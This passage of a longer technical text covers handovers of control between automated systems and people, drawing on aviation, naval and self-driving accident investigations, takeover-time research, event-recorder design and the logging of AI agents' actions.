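5. **Shift authority without a jump.** Her controls start from the speed and steering angle that the vehicle already has.
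6. **Confirm who has control.** The screen shows that she is driving, and she acknowledges it.
7. **Fall back if nobody responds.** If she hasn't taken over by a set deadline, the vehicle stops while it still has room to do so.

The software has to keep driving until the fifth step. If it gives up control before warning the driver, nobody is driving while she works out what is happening.

### Bumpless transfer

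Control engineers call a transfer bumpless if the command to the equipment doesn't jump when control changes hands. They met the problem in process plants long before anyone automated a car. Take a controller that heats a tank by opening a steam valve. A common type, the proportional-integral controller, calculates:

valve opening = K × e + S

Here e is the error (how far the tank is below its target temperature), and K sets how strongly the controller reacts to it. S is a stored correction that grows while the tank is too cold and shrinks while it is too hot.

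Suppose an operator has been holding the valve 60% open by hand. The tank is 2 degrees too cold, K is 5 percentage points per degree, and S is still 20% from when the controller last ran. When the operator switches to automatic, the controller calculates 5 × 2 + 20 = 30%. The valve jumps from 60% to 30%, although nothing in the tank has changed.

To prevent this, the controller works out S from the valve's current position: 60 − 5 × 2 = 50%. Its first command is then 10 + 50 = 60%, and it adjusts the valve gradually from there. Most controllers recalculate S continuously while a person is in control, which engineers call tracking. Without tracking, a controller may keep adding to S for as long as the error lasts, even though its calculations have no effect on the valve. The jump then gets larger the longer the person has been in control.

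Before control passes from the machine to a person, the person's controls have to match the machine's. In the delivery centre, a motor could turn the operator's steering wheel to match the vehicle's steering. Suppose the vehicle is in a gentle bend with its front wheels turned by 1 degree, while the operator's wheel is centred. If the vehicle followed her wheel at once, it would go straight on. At 50 km/h, with 2.5 metres between its axles, it would be about 0.7 metres off its path after one second.

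A designer can also blend the two commands over a second or two:

command = (1 − w) × machine's command + w × person's command

Blending averages the operator's and the software's commands during the transfer, with the weight w on whichever is taking over rising from 0 to 1. This avoids a sudden jump in the command, but neither has full control during the transfer, and two sensible commands can combine into a bad one. If the software steers left around an obstacle and the operator steers right, the averaged command steers the vehicle straight into it. Blending therefore suits calm transfers, in which both would do roughly the same thing.

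### Air France 447

Even if the controls don't jump during a transfer, it can still fail because the person taking over may make an abrupt input. This happened on Air France Flight 447 after icing disrupted the airspeed readings and the autopilot disconnected. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the French investigators, the BEA, listed both the disconnection and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" among the causes.

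When the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected, the captain had already left the cockpit and two copilots were at the controls. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the system that sets engine thrust disengaged along with the autopilot, and turbulence made the aircraft hard to control by hand. The pilot who was flying was startled and inadvertently commanded a steep climb while trying to level the wings. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, and neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The aircraft left its flight envelope less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

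The autopilot probably couldn't have given much warning, because the readings failed suddenly. But the crew received a series of messages about functions that had switched off, and none of them identified the common cause. The best response was to change very little until they understood it, since the aircraft had been flying level with suitable thrust. The sensors that measure the aircraft's attitude (its tilt relative to the horizon) were still working. A different design might have used them to hold pitch and thrust steady for a short time while the crew read a single message about the airspeed. This would have been better for the pilots than an immediate takeover, though holding pitch and thrust for too long would have been risky, especially in turbulence.

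The cockpit recordings also show a failed transfer of control between the pilots. About a minute and a half after the disconnection, the copilot in the left seat announced that he was taking the controls and gave his sidestick priority. The other copilot took priority back almost immediately without saying so. The sidesticks on an A330 move independently, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. Flying instructors teach a three-part exchange to prevent this confusion. The pilot giving up control says "you have the controls", the other replies "I have the controls", and the first repeats "you have the controls". The exchange takes about three seconds and leaves both pilots agreed on who is flying.

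### USS John S. McCain

The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain had no such shared belief when their ship collided with a tanker in 2017. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), the official US investigation, describes how the destroyer seemed to lose its steering while overtaking the tanker in a busy shipping lane in the Singapore Strait.

The trouble began with an order to transfer thrust control from the helm to a neighbouring station, the lee helm. The Maritime Executive reports that Navy investigators found the captain had given this order without planning or clear notification. According to GlobalSpec, an engineering site, a crew member transferring thrust control accidentally transferred steering as well. The helmsman's wheel stopped having any effect, and he reported a loss of steering, although the steering still worked from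 the lee helm. The ships collided about three minutes after his report.

The crew had three minutes, far longer than the few seconds that drivers usually get, but spent them on the wrong problem. Senior officers did not question the report that the steering had failed. Meanwhile, control became more scattered. Splash247's *Insufficient training cited over US destroyer collision with a tanker off Singapore* lists two further causes of the turn: the left and right throttles were at different settings, and the rudder was briefly turned to port from a backup steering position.

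A display therefore has to show who has control of each function separately. "The lee helm has control" would have been misleading about the throttles, even though it was true of the steering.

The NTSB found that the ship's manual mode had made the accidental transfer possible. In a safer design, one station offers control, and the transfer happens only when the other accepts. Another station should still be able to seize control without an offer if the helmsman collapses, but only through a deliberate action that triggers a loud announcement at every station.

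Training would also have helped. The NTSB named the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, as the probable cause. It treated the steering mode as a contributing factor. According to findings reproduced in the boating magazine PassageMaker, the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely, and the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations.

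### The Tempe collision

An Uber test vehicle gave its operator almost no chance to take over before it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The vehicle was driving itself at about 70 km/h with one operator on board, and Herzberg was walking her bicycle across the road.

The NTSB investigated this collision as well, and reconstructed the last few seconds from the vehicle's data:

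| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The sensors detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and didn't correctly predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a collision was imminent, which started a one-second delay before any response |
| 0.2 seconds | The vehicle began to slow and sounded an alert |
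| 0.02 seconds | The operator took the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay because its software often raised false alarms, and braking hard for each one would have been dangerous. The company relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies during that second, but the vehicle didn't alert her until the delay was over. She had been looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before impact.

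That alert came too late for even an excellent operator to use. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) cites a Google report on 272 occasions when the company's professional test drivers had to respond to an automation failure on public roads. The drivers took 0.84 seconds on average, four times as long as the Tempe operator had.

The NTSB concluded that the operator could probably have avoided the collision if she had been watching the road. It gave her distraction as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each vehicle from two people to one, and had no adequate way to counter the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

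An alert 5.6 seconds before impact might have saved Herzberg's life, but the software didn't detect that it had reached its limit. It needed a cruder test that didn't depend on classifying the object correctly. For example, the vehicle could have slowed down and alerted the operator whenever the software kept reclassifying an object in or near its path.

### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The experiments gave 520 average times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

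Many experiments compared two conditions directly, so Zhang and colleagues could estimate what makes people faster or slower.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower (few studies) |
| Traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower (few studies) |
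| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster (few studies) |

The effect of the time budget shows that drivers don't always take over as fast as they can. With more time, they first check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Because a slow takeover can be a careful one, Zhang and colleagues advise against making a low average takeover time a design goal. They recommend longer-range sensors, to give drivers enough time, and preparing drivers better. They expect little benefit from new kinds of alert.

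The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is a poor guide to real roads. Nearly all the experiments used driving simulators, and many participants took over repeatedly within a short session, which made them faster. Experimenters also excluded participants who didn't react at all when calculating their averages.

Most of these experiments put drivers under time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without it, such as when a car is about to leave the motorway on which its automation works. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), and a voice asked them to resume control when they felt it was safe. They took a median of about 4.6 seconds when they only had to watch the road, and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Without the reading task, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University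 of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

Some drivers were also slow to respond on real roads. When Eriksson, Banks and Stanton repeated the test with twelve people in a Tesla on British motorways, the median takeover time fell to 3.1 seconds, but the slowest takeover took 15.4 seconds. The median may have fallen because the risk was real, because the drivers had more experience of driver assistance, or because the Tesla's controls were easier to use than the simulator's touch screen. Drivers in both tests expected the request, since one came every 30 to 45 seconds, so a driver who has heard no request for two hours may be slower.

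### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

All these times end when the driver acts on the controls, which may be well before she understands the traffic around her. Some of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed counted takeover as complete once the driver had turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10%. A driver could do either by reflex. Several studies found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but steered or braked dangerously hard.

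A driver taking over from an automated system needs several seconds to understand the surrounding traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter, in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), showed 34 people video clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road. Their placements became more accurate as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their estimates of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants watched the screen closely from the start and did not have to steer, so drivers in a real handover may need longer.

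A designer should therefore measure both how long the operator takes to act on the controls and how long she takes to be able to correctly answer questions about the scene, such as whether there is a vehicle in the next lane. If the first takes 3 seconds and the second takes 10, she drives for 7 seconds without knowing enough about the scene. The system can help by limiting what she has to do in that period, for example by keeping the car in its lane and at the same distance from the car in front until she deliberately changes either.

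Remote operators are likely to need more time to take control than drivers. A driver who looks up from a magazine has felt the car brake and turn, and remembers which road she is on. An operator in a delivery centre may be seeing the street for the first time that day. She can't feel the vehicle move, and the video reaches her late. If the delay is 0.2 seconds, a vehicle at 50 km/h is already 2.8 metres beyond the position she sees. Replaying the last ten seconds at double speed might help her understand how the scene developed, but would take five seconds of the time budget.

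### Setting the time budget

The time budget has to cover the slow takeovers, because they are the ones that cause accidents. Takeover times are typically lopsided: most are close together, but a few are much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, is a simple way to describe this. The time that a given share of takeovers exceeds is:

median × e^(z × spread)

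The value of z depends on the share. It is 1.28 for the slowest 10% of takeovers, 1.645 for the slowest 5% and 2.33 for the slowest 1%. With a median of 4.6 seconds and an illustrative spread of 0.6, the results for a vehicle at 50 km/h are:

| Time budget | Distance covered | Takeovers that are too slow |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 seconds (median) | 64 metres | 50% |
| 5.5 seconds (mean) | 76 metres | 38% |
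| 10 seconds | 139 metres | about 10% |
| 12.3 seconds | 171 metres | 5% |
| 18.6 seconds | 258 metres | 1% |

If a company allowed operators only the average takeover time, more than a third of its takeovers would be unfinished when the vehicle reached the roadworks. If the operators took control of two vehicles an hour, even ten seconds would be too short about once every five hours.

The spread of 0.6 is an assumption, and the simulator results don't fit any single value well. The middle half of the unhurried takeovers lay within 1.6 seconds of one another, which suggests a spread of only about 0.26 and a 95th percentile of about 7 seconds. But the slowest of the roughly 300 such takeovers in the study took more than 25 seconds, which should practically never happen with so narrow a spread. A spread of 0.6 exaggerates the ordinary differences between drivers but gives about the right odds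 of a takeover that slow. A company would need thousands of recorded takeovers by its own operators to estimate the slow end of the distribution properly.

Published recommendations differ for similar reasons. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that found 10 seconds adequate. They decline to recommend a figure because accidents may depend on cases more extreme than experiments capture, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Eriksson, quoted by the University of Southampton, warns that giving drivers 7 seconds can make them swerve or brake harshly in situations that were never urgent. He and his co-authors suggest that designers accommodate the 5th to the 95th percentile. That is better than designing for the average but still leaves out one takeover in twenty, so the designer has to decide what happens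 in those cases.

The time budget must also leave room for the vehicle to stop if nobody responds:

time budget = (distance to the limit − stopping distance) ÷ speed

Suppose the vehicle's map shows the roadworks when they are 300 metres away. Braking gently to a stop, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 48 metres. This leaves the operator (300 − 48) ÷ 13.9 ≈ 18 seconds to take over, and by the same assumptions about one takeover in a hundred would be slower. If the vehicle relies on a sensor that detects the roadworks at 100 metres, the operator has less than 4 seconds, and nearly two takeovers in three would be too slow. In that case the vehicle should start slowing down immediately and transfer control once it has stopped.

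### Giving control back to the machine

Designers pay less attention to the return of control to the machine, perhaps because the machine responds instantly, but the person does not. In the study by Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, drivers took a median of 4.2 seconds in the simulator and 3.2 seconds on the road to switch the automation on after a message that it was available. The slowest took more than 23 seconds in both settings. Some may have been waiting for a moment that felt safe, so a road layout that requires every driver to switch on the automation within a few seconds would probably fail.

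The machine should accept control only if it can drive safely in the current conditions, and it must clearly show whether it has accepted. If the operator presses the button and lets go of the wheel but the software rejects the request, nobody is driving. She should therefore keep control until the screen confirms that the software has it. A button that lights up when pressed isn't enough, because it would show only that she had requested the transfer. The valve light at Three Mile Island similarly showed only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position.

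The software also needs up-to-date information when it resumes control. If the operator has driven around a closed street, the software should plan a new route from the vehicle's current position. Otherwise it may turn back towards the closure that made it call the operator.

### An AI agent that hands over unfinished work

The same steps apply to AI agents, although a person usually has minutes or hours to take over from one. Suppose a company tells an agent to refund 300 customers. The agent completes 180 refunds, and the payment service stops responding during the next one.

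An agent has to detect its limit before it does damage. If an agent issuing 300 refunds can't tell whether the last payment went through, trying again might pay that customer twice. It should stop and alert a named employee, not just write to a log that nobody reads. The handover should give her the original instruction and the deadline, and state that 180 refunds are complete, one is uncertain and 119 have not started. It should also list anything the agent changed along the way, such as a setting it switched off temporarily. Gaube and colleagues treat sufficient situation awareness as a requirement for a safe handover. If the agent reported only "I ran into a problem with the refunds", the employee would need a long investigation to gain that awareness.

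A quick click on "accept" would not prove that she is ready to take over. The agent could ask her to choose what to do about the uncertain payment, which she can't do sensibly without reading the agent's written account of events. The agent may have made a mistake in it, so she should be able to check it against the payment service's own records.

When an employee takes over from the agent, the company's software should withdraw the agent's permission to make payments. Otherwise, the agent may retry the payments when the service recovers, while the employee is making them by hand. This would repeat the problem on the USS John S. McCain, where two stations were acting on the same ship. A label on the task should show that the employee now owns it.

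Suppose an operator takes over payments from an agent, pays 40 customers and then hands back the rest. If the agent continues from its old list, it will pay those 40 again. It has to read the current records first, much as a bumpless controller recalculates its stored correction from the valve's actual position.

If she doesn't respond, the agent should leave the refunds paused and alert someone else before the deadline. Waiting is fairly safe here because no customer loses money they already have. An agent that had switched off a security check while it worked should switch it back on before it waits for anyone.

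### Should anyone rely on an emergency handover?

Some safety engineers hold that a system should never depend on an inattentive person to take over in an emergency. The evidence on takeover times strongly supports this view. The slowest people take several times as long as the average, some don't respond at all, and those who respond quickly may do so badly. Training doesn't remove the problem, since the pilots of Air France 447 and the operator in Tempe were professionals, all better prepared than a driver whose car allows her to read or watch a film.

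A person may add little safety when a vehicle can stop automatically. Suppose an emergency handover comes too late in 100 of 1,000 cases, and an automatic stop fails in 10 of 1,000. If the vehicle stops automatically whenever the person is too late, and the two kinds of failure are independent, both fail in only 1 of 1,000 cases. The combination has the fewest failures, but almost all of the improvement over relying on the person alone comes from the automatic stop.

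The person can make the result worse by taking over. Suppose that in 20 of the 1,000 cases she takes over in time but steers the wrong way, and her action cancels the automatic stop. There are now 21 failures, compared with 10 if the automatic stop had acted alone. The designer therefore has to measure how well people take over as well as how quickly, and may have to keep some protection, such as automatic braking for obstacles, active after the person takes control.

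The main argument against a complete ban is that some machines have no adequate automatic response. An autopilot that has lost its airspeed readings can't stop the aircraft, and the pilots may be the only ones who can land it. Pilots saved the Lion Air aircraft the day before its accident. Designers of such machines have to rely on people to some extent, and should keep them attentive, train them for the handover and have the machine keep the situation stable for as long as it can. A driver whose car lets her look away can't provide the same protection, however clear the takeover request is.

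Planned transfers are much easier to justify. If a car announces its motorway exit two minutes ahead and can stop safely if nobody responds, a driver who takes 25 seconds to take over adds little risk. The delivery company can go further and make most of its remote transfers while the vehicle is stationary, so that the operator can take as long as she needs to look around before it moves. The vehicle would block a lane for longer, however, and on a busy road the company would have to count that as a hazard too.

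## Recording what is needed to investigate an incident

Some of the delivery company's transfers will fail even if it arranges them carefully, and investigators will need records to find out why, because people don't reliably remember events that last a few seconds. Investigators of the Tempe collision could reconstruct its last 5.6 seconds because the vehicle had recorded the software's changing estimates about the pedestrian and when the operator took the wheel.

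An event recorder is a protected device or store that keeps data from before, during and after an incident. It is safer to choose what to record by starting from the questions an investigator will ask than by saving whatever signals are already available, because those usually describe the machine much better than the person.

| Question | What to record | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
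| What did the machine sense? | Sensor readings and faults; the objects it detected and how it classified them | Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian in Tempe |
| What did it decide and do? | Each command, and separately the measured result | At Three Mile Island, the control system had sent the signal to close a valve that stayed open |
| What did the operator see and hear? | Each alert and the time it appeared; the contents of the screen; the video delay | The USS John S. McCain's display named the steering station in type too small to notice |
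| What did the operator do? | Steering, braking, button presses and acknowledgements | A pilot of Air France 447 commanded a steep climb |
| Who had control? | The controller of each function; every offer, acceptance and refusal | The McCain's crew transferred steering by accident |
| Which version was running? | Versions of the software, learned model, map and settings | Cruise changed its software after the 2023 collision, so later tests would not show how the car behaved that night |

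Investigators can't answer all of these questions from the vehicle's log alone. The vehicle can log when it sent a request for help, but only the operator's workstation can log when the request appeared on her screen.

### A specimen record

Suppose vehicle 17 is driving at 50 km/h when its map shows roadworks 300 metres ahead, again giving the operator about 18 seconds to take over. The record lists the facts that stay the same throughout, then the events. The fixed facts are the software, model, map and screen versions, a code for the operator, and the largest possible clock error, here 0.05 seconds.

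| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32:05.00 | Vehicle | Roadworks 300 m ahead; takeover request sent; deadline 14:32:23.10 |
| 14:32:05.12 | Centre | Request received and assigned to operator B |
| 14:32:05.15 | Screen | Request open behind the window of an earlier request; no sound |
| 14:32:17.40 | Screen | Request visible; alert sounds |
| 14:32:22.00 | Screen | Operator B presses "accept" |
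| 14:32:22.10 | Vehicle | Acceptance received; her steering wheel not yet aligned; software keeps steering and speed |
| 14:32:23.10 | Vehicle | Deadline passed; transfer cancelled; braking begins |
| 14:32:30.04 | Vehicle | Wheel sensors measure zero speed |
| 14:32:32.30 | Vehicle | Impact from behind |

From the vehicle's entries alone, the operator would seem to have taken 17 seconds to respond. The screen's entries show that another window hid the request for the first 12 seconds and that she responded 4.6 seconds after it became visible, about the same as the median driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator. The company should therefore correct its screen software, as retraining her would do little good.

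The record also shows that the vehicle's software controlled steering and speed the whole time, so she didn't cause the braking. To explain why the van behind failed to stop, investigators would also need the rear camera's video and proof that the brake lights came on.

### Sampling rates and synchronised clocks

The sampling rate is the number of readings a recorder saves per second. Suppose an operator taps the brake for 0.2 seconds. A recorder that samples twice a second takes a reading every 0.5 seconds, so it has only a 40% chance of recording the tap. At ten samples a second, it records the tap about twice. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h also moves 6.9 metres between readings at the lower rate and 1.4 metres at the higher one.

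It is better for a recorder to save each button press and change of control when it happens, with an exact time, than to sample at fixed intervals. The Tempe operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and a recorder that sampled ten times a second might not have shown which came first.

Exact times are useful only if the clocks agree. In the specimen, the operator pressed "accept" 0.1 seconds before the vehicle received her answer. If the centre's clock had been 0.3 seconds fast, the log would show the vehicle receiving the answer before she gave it.

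Computers can measure such a difference by exchanging messages. Suppose the vehicle sends a message at time t₁ on its own clock. The centre receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃, both on the centre's clock, and the reply reaches the vehicle at t₄ on the vehicle's clock. The centre's clock is ahead by:

[(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] ÷ 2

With times of 0, 350, 360 and 110 milliseconds, this gives (350 + 250) ÷ 2 = 300 milliseconds. The calculation assumes both messages took equally long. They spent a total of 100 milliseconds on the network (110 minus the 10 the centre took to reply), so the result can be wrong by at most 50 milliseconds. The company should save the original times as well as the corrected ones, in case the correction turns out to be wrong.

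### Keeping the minutes before the event

The cause of an incident may be over before the incident triggers a recording. Recorders therefore use a ring buffer, a store that continuously replaces its oldest data with new data. A trigger, such as a takeover request or an impact, makes the recorder copy the buffer to permanent storage and keep saving new data for a set time.

The recording buffer has to be long enough to include the cause of the incident. Cruise's software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before the collision, and the helmsman of the USS John S. McCain reported losing steering about three minutes before the ship collided.

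Some incidents do not trigger a recording. For example, a car detects no fault when it fails to recognise a closed road, or when it passes a cyclist and frightens them into hitting a parked car. Operators, police officers and members of the public therefore need a way to request a recording, and the buffer must keep data long enough for them to do so.

For ordinary signals, the company may not need a trigger. Suppose each vehicle records 200 signals of 8 bytes each, ten times a second:

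200 × 8 × 10 = 16,000 bytes a second

Forty vehicles that each run for 12 hours a day (43,200 seconds) produce:

16,000 × 40 × 43,200 ≈ 28 GB a day, or about 5 TB in 180 days

A single hard drive can hold that, so cost is no excuse for deleting the signals within days.

Four cameras at 2 megabits a second each produce 1 MB of video a second per vehicle, about 60 times as much data as all the signals together. The fleet would produce 1.7 TB of video a day and about 310 TB in 180 days. If the company keeps only the two minutes before each request, the three minutes an operator spends on it and the minute afterwards, the video for the 240 requests in a 12-hour day takes up 86 GB, or about 16 TB in 180 days.

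### Aircraft and car recorders

Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which saves readings such as altitude and control positions, and a cockpit voice recorder, which saves the crew's speech and other sounds. Both run continuously and overwrite their oldest data, so even an undamaged recorder can lose the evidence of an accident if it keeps running afterward.

In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The crew returned safely. The voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound. The airline's manual required pilots to cut the recorder's power after an accident if possible, but they didn't, and by the time maintenance staff reached the aircraft, the recorder had recorded over the flight.

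The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) describes how the loss limited the investigation. The captain and a flight attendant had repeatedly failed to reach each other over the interphone while the pilots wore oxygen masks. Investigators couldn't tell whether noise alone caused the failures, so they couldn't say whether better equipment, procedures or training would help.

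Overwriting is a common problem. The NTSB lists 22 investigations it has affected since October 2018, including this one. Ten involved runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. The aircraft are often undamaged and keep flying, so the recorder keeps running and can record over the incident.

In 2003 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to add switching off the recorder to their checklists, but crews kept forgetting. After Flight 1282, Alaska Airlines made dispatchers and maintenance controllers, as well as pilots, responsible for preserving the recording. A longer recording is more dependable because it gives people more time to save it before it is overwritten. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum from two hours to 25 on affected new aircraft.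 A 2024 law gives airlines until May 2030 to refit existing aircraft.

A car's event data recorder keeps far less. It is usually part of the airbag controller, and US rules originally required only five seconds of data from before a crash, sampled twice a second. In December 2024 the US road-safety regulator adopted a rule that extends this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. In the specimen, vehicle 17 sent the takeover request 27 seconds before the impact, so even a 20-second recording would miss it.

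The difference arose because engineers designed car recorders to study how well airbags and seat belts worked, for which the last few seconds are enough. The basic US list of signals covers speed, braking and seat belts, but not whether automation was driving. Recorders for automated driving come under separate rules. Carmakers also collect much more detailed data through their own systems, but outsiders may have trouble getting it.

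### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla, claiming that Autopilot was defective, and the two sides spent more than a year arguing over the crash data.

According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), a Tesla normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot after a crash and sends it to the company. Tesla's servers unpack the file and index its contents by the car's computer number and the trip number. Tesla can use a snapshot to produce a video of what the car's systems were detecting and commanding.

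The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the front camera and a diagnostic log. It said it searched for the snapshot under both numbers, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent it. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and discovered that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, so the company had held the data for more than five years.

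The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it, and asked the judge to decide the case in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. Tesla called it an honest mistake. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida found negligence but not enough evidence of bad faith, and noted that the plaintiffs had received everything three months before the trial. It ordered Tesla to pay the costs and fees reasonably related to the dispute over the snapshot. Tesla's lawyer later told a reporter that the company had been "clumsy", according to The Spokesman-Review.

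Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a jury held Tesla liable for $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, although the driver had admitted being distracted. Tesla challenged the verdict, arguing that evidence about the missing data had misled the jury (Fortune, 2025). Only the jurors could say how much that evidence affected the award.

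According to the court, the recorder and the upload both worked, but the search failed. A company can test its searches with little effort. Once a month, someone who didn't build the system could pick ten past requests at random and try to retrieve the complete record of each. The case also shows the value of having someone else hold a second copy, since the plaintiffs found the snapshot in a computer that the police had kept.

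### Protection, retention and access

A delivery vehicle should save its record in local storage that can survive a crash and a power failure, and send a copy to the centre. If every entry has a serial number, a missing number reveals a gap. The centre should confirm each upload, and the vehicle should keep its copy until it receives the confirmation.

To reveal alterations, the software can chain the entries together. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, and even a tiny change in the data almost certainly produces a different code. The software calculates:

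code of entry n = hash(entry n, code of entry n − 1)

Altering entry 50 changes its code, and therefore the codes of all later entries. An employee with full access could recalculate them all, so the company should send the latest code every hour to an outsider, such as its insurer. The outsider can then detect any change to entries written before the latest code was sent, without seeing the entries. The chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

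Deleting routine records after 180 days may be reasonable, but records of a serious crash can be needed years later. The Benavides family sued almost two years after the collision, and the plaintiffs requested the crash data two years after that. The company therefore needs a hold, an instruction that stops the deletion of everything connected with an incident. An impact or similar event should trigger the hold automatically, and only someone outside the team under investigation should be able to lift it.

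Investigators also need to understand the data they receive, so the company should keep a description of each signal, its units and its possible values for every software version. Without that description, investigators can't interpret a 4 in the "mode" column unless someone remembers what it meant. The system should log who opens each record.

### Records of AI agents

The same questions apply to an AI agent, but the record has different contents. Take the agent that was refunding 300 customers when the payment service stopped responding. If one customer later complains of receiving no money, or receiving it twice, the investigator needs:

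- **The model version and settings.** A label such as "latest" isn't enough, because the developer may have replaced the model since.
- **The inputs.** These include the employee's instruction and any standing instructions from the company or the developer.
- **The retrieved data.** If the agent read a refund policy on a web page, the record needs the text itself, because the page may change.
- **The tool calls.** These are the agent's requests to other software, each with its exact content, time and answer. An entry that shows a payment request without an answer explains why one refund was uncertain.
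- **The approvals.** The record should show who approved an action and what the approval screen displayed.

The company can't recover these later by giving the agent the same task again, because many models choose each word partly at random from the likely candidates. If the original run involved 20 choices and a rerun had a 90% chance of repeating each one, it would repeat all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

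Removing the random choice doesn't guarantee the same output. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order of additions can matter. If a computer kept only four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice would give 1,000, but adding 0.4 to 0.4 first and then to 1,000 would give 1,001. A server may group calculations differently depending on how many other users it has. Real rounding errors are much smaller than in this example, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and every later word then depends on that choice. The payment service and the web page may also have changed in the meantime.

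Reruns are still useful for measuring how often a failure happens. If investigators feed the saved inputs and tool answers to the same model 1,000 times and it sends a duplicate payment in 30 of those runs, they know the failure recurs about 3% of the time. Asking the model why it sent the payment is less useful, because it would write a new explanation that may be plausible but isn't a record of what happened in the original run.

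When several agents work together, one agent's log may not explain a failure. Suppose one agent lists the customers who are owed refunds and another pays them. If the first agent lists a customer twice, the paying agent's log shows only that it paid everyone on the list. An investigator has to connect both logs to find the error, which is far easier if every message includes its sender's identity and a timestamp from a synchronised clock.

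The connected logs can show what each agent sent and when. They are weaker evidence of why the second agent listed the customer twice. Even if the agent wrote out its reasoning at the time, that reasoning may not fully reflect what produced its actions.

### Two draft standards for AI logs

Standards bodies are preparing two documents on what AI systems should log. The draft of the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). It describes a log entry as a time, a source, an event type, the data and often a severity level. One of its examples of an event is a user overriding the system. It also defines a transfer of control as one controller releasing control and another taking it over, and a designer would want to log a handover in the same terms.

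The draft requires providers to choose which events to log according to risk, and to explain their choice in the technical documentation. They must also justify the accuracy of their timestamps and specify how the system reacts to failures such as a full log. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, logging can start during normal operation, after an automatic check or when a person intervenes. The draft's introduction notes that logging costs money and can slow a system down.

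The European Committee for Standardization's draft EN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, builds on the international document and supports the logging duties in the EU's AI Act. It counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, so an operator's failure to answer by the deadline would qualify. If a hazardous situation can cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs long enough to identify and attribute that harm, which might take far longer than 180 days.

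The European draft calls for logs that let an authority or provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This aim is narrower than an accident investigator's. Vehicle 17 might pass that test because it requested help, waited and stopped as its designers intended, even though a window on the operator's screen hid the request. A provider who follows the standard should still check whether the log records what the operator saw.

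*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that neither the international nor the European standard was final in June 2026. The international standard had reached its final draft, and the German standards body, DIN, still lists the German version as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish the standard in May 2027. A contract that refers to either standard should name the exact version.

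### Privacy and the operator

A complete record of a handover can show where the operator looked, how fast she responded and what she said to a colleague. If her employer used it to rank staff or set bonuses, she would have a reason to press "accept" before she understood the scene. She might also stop reporting near misses if each report gave her manager access to her recordings.

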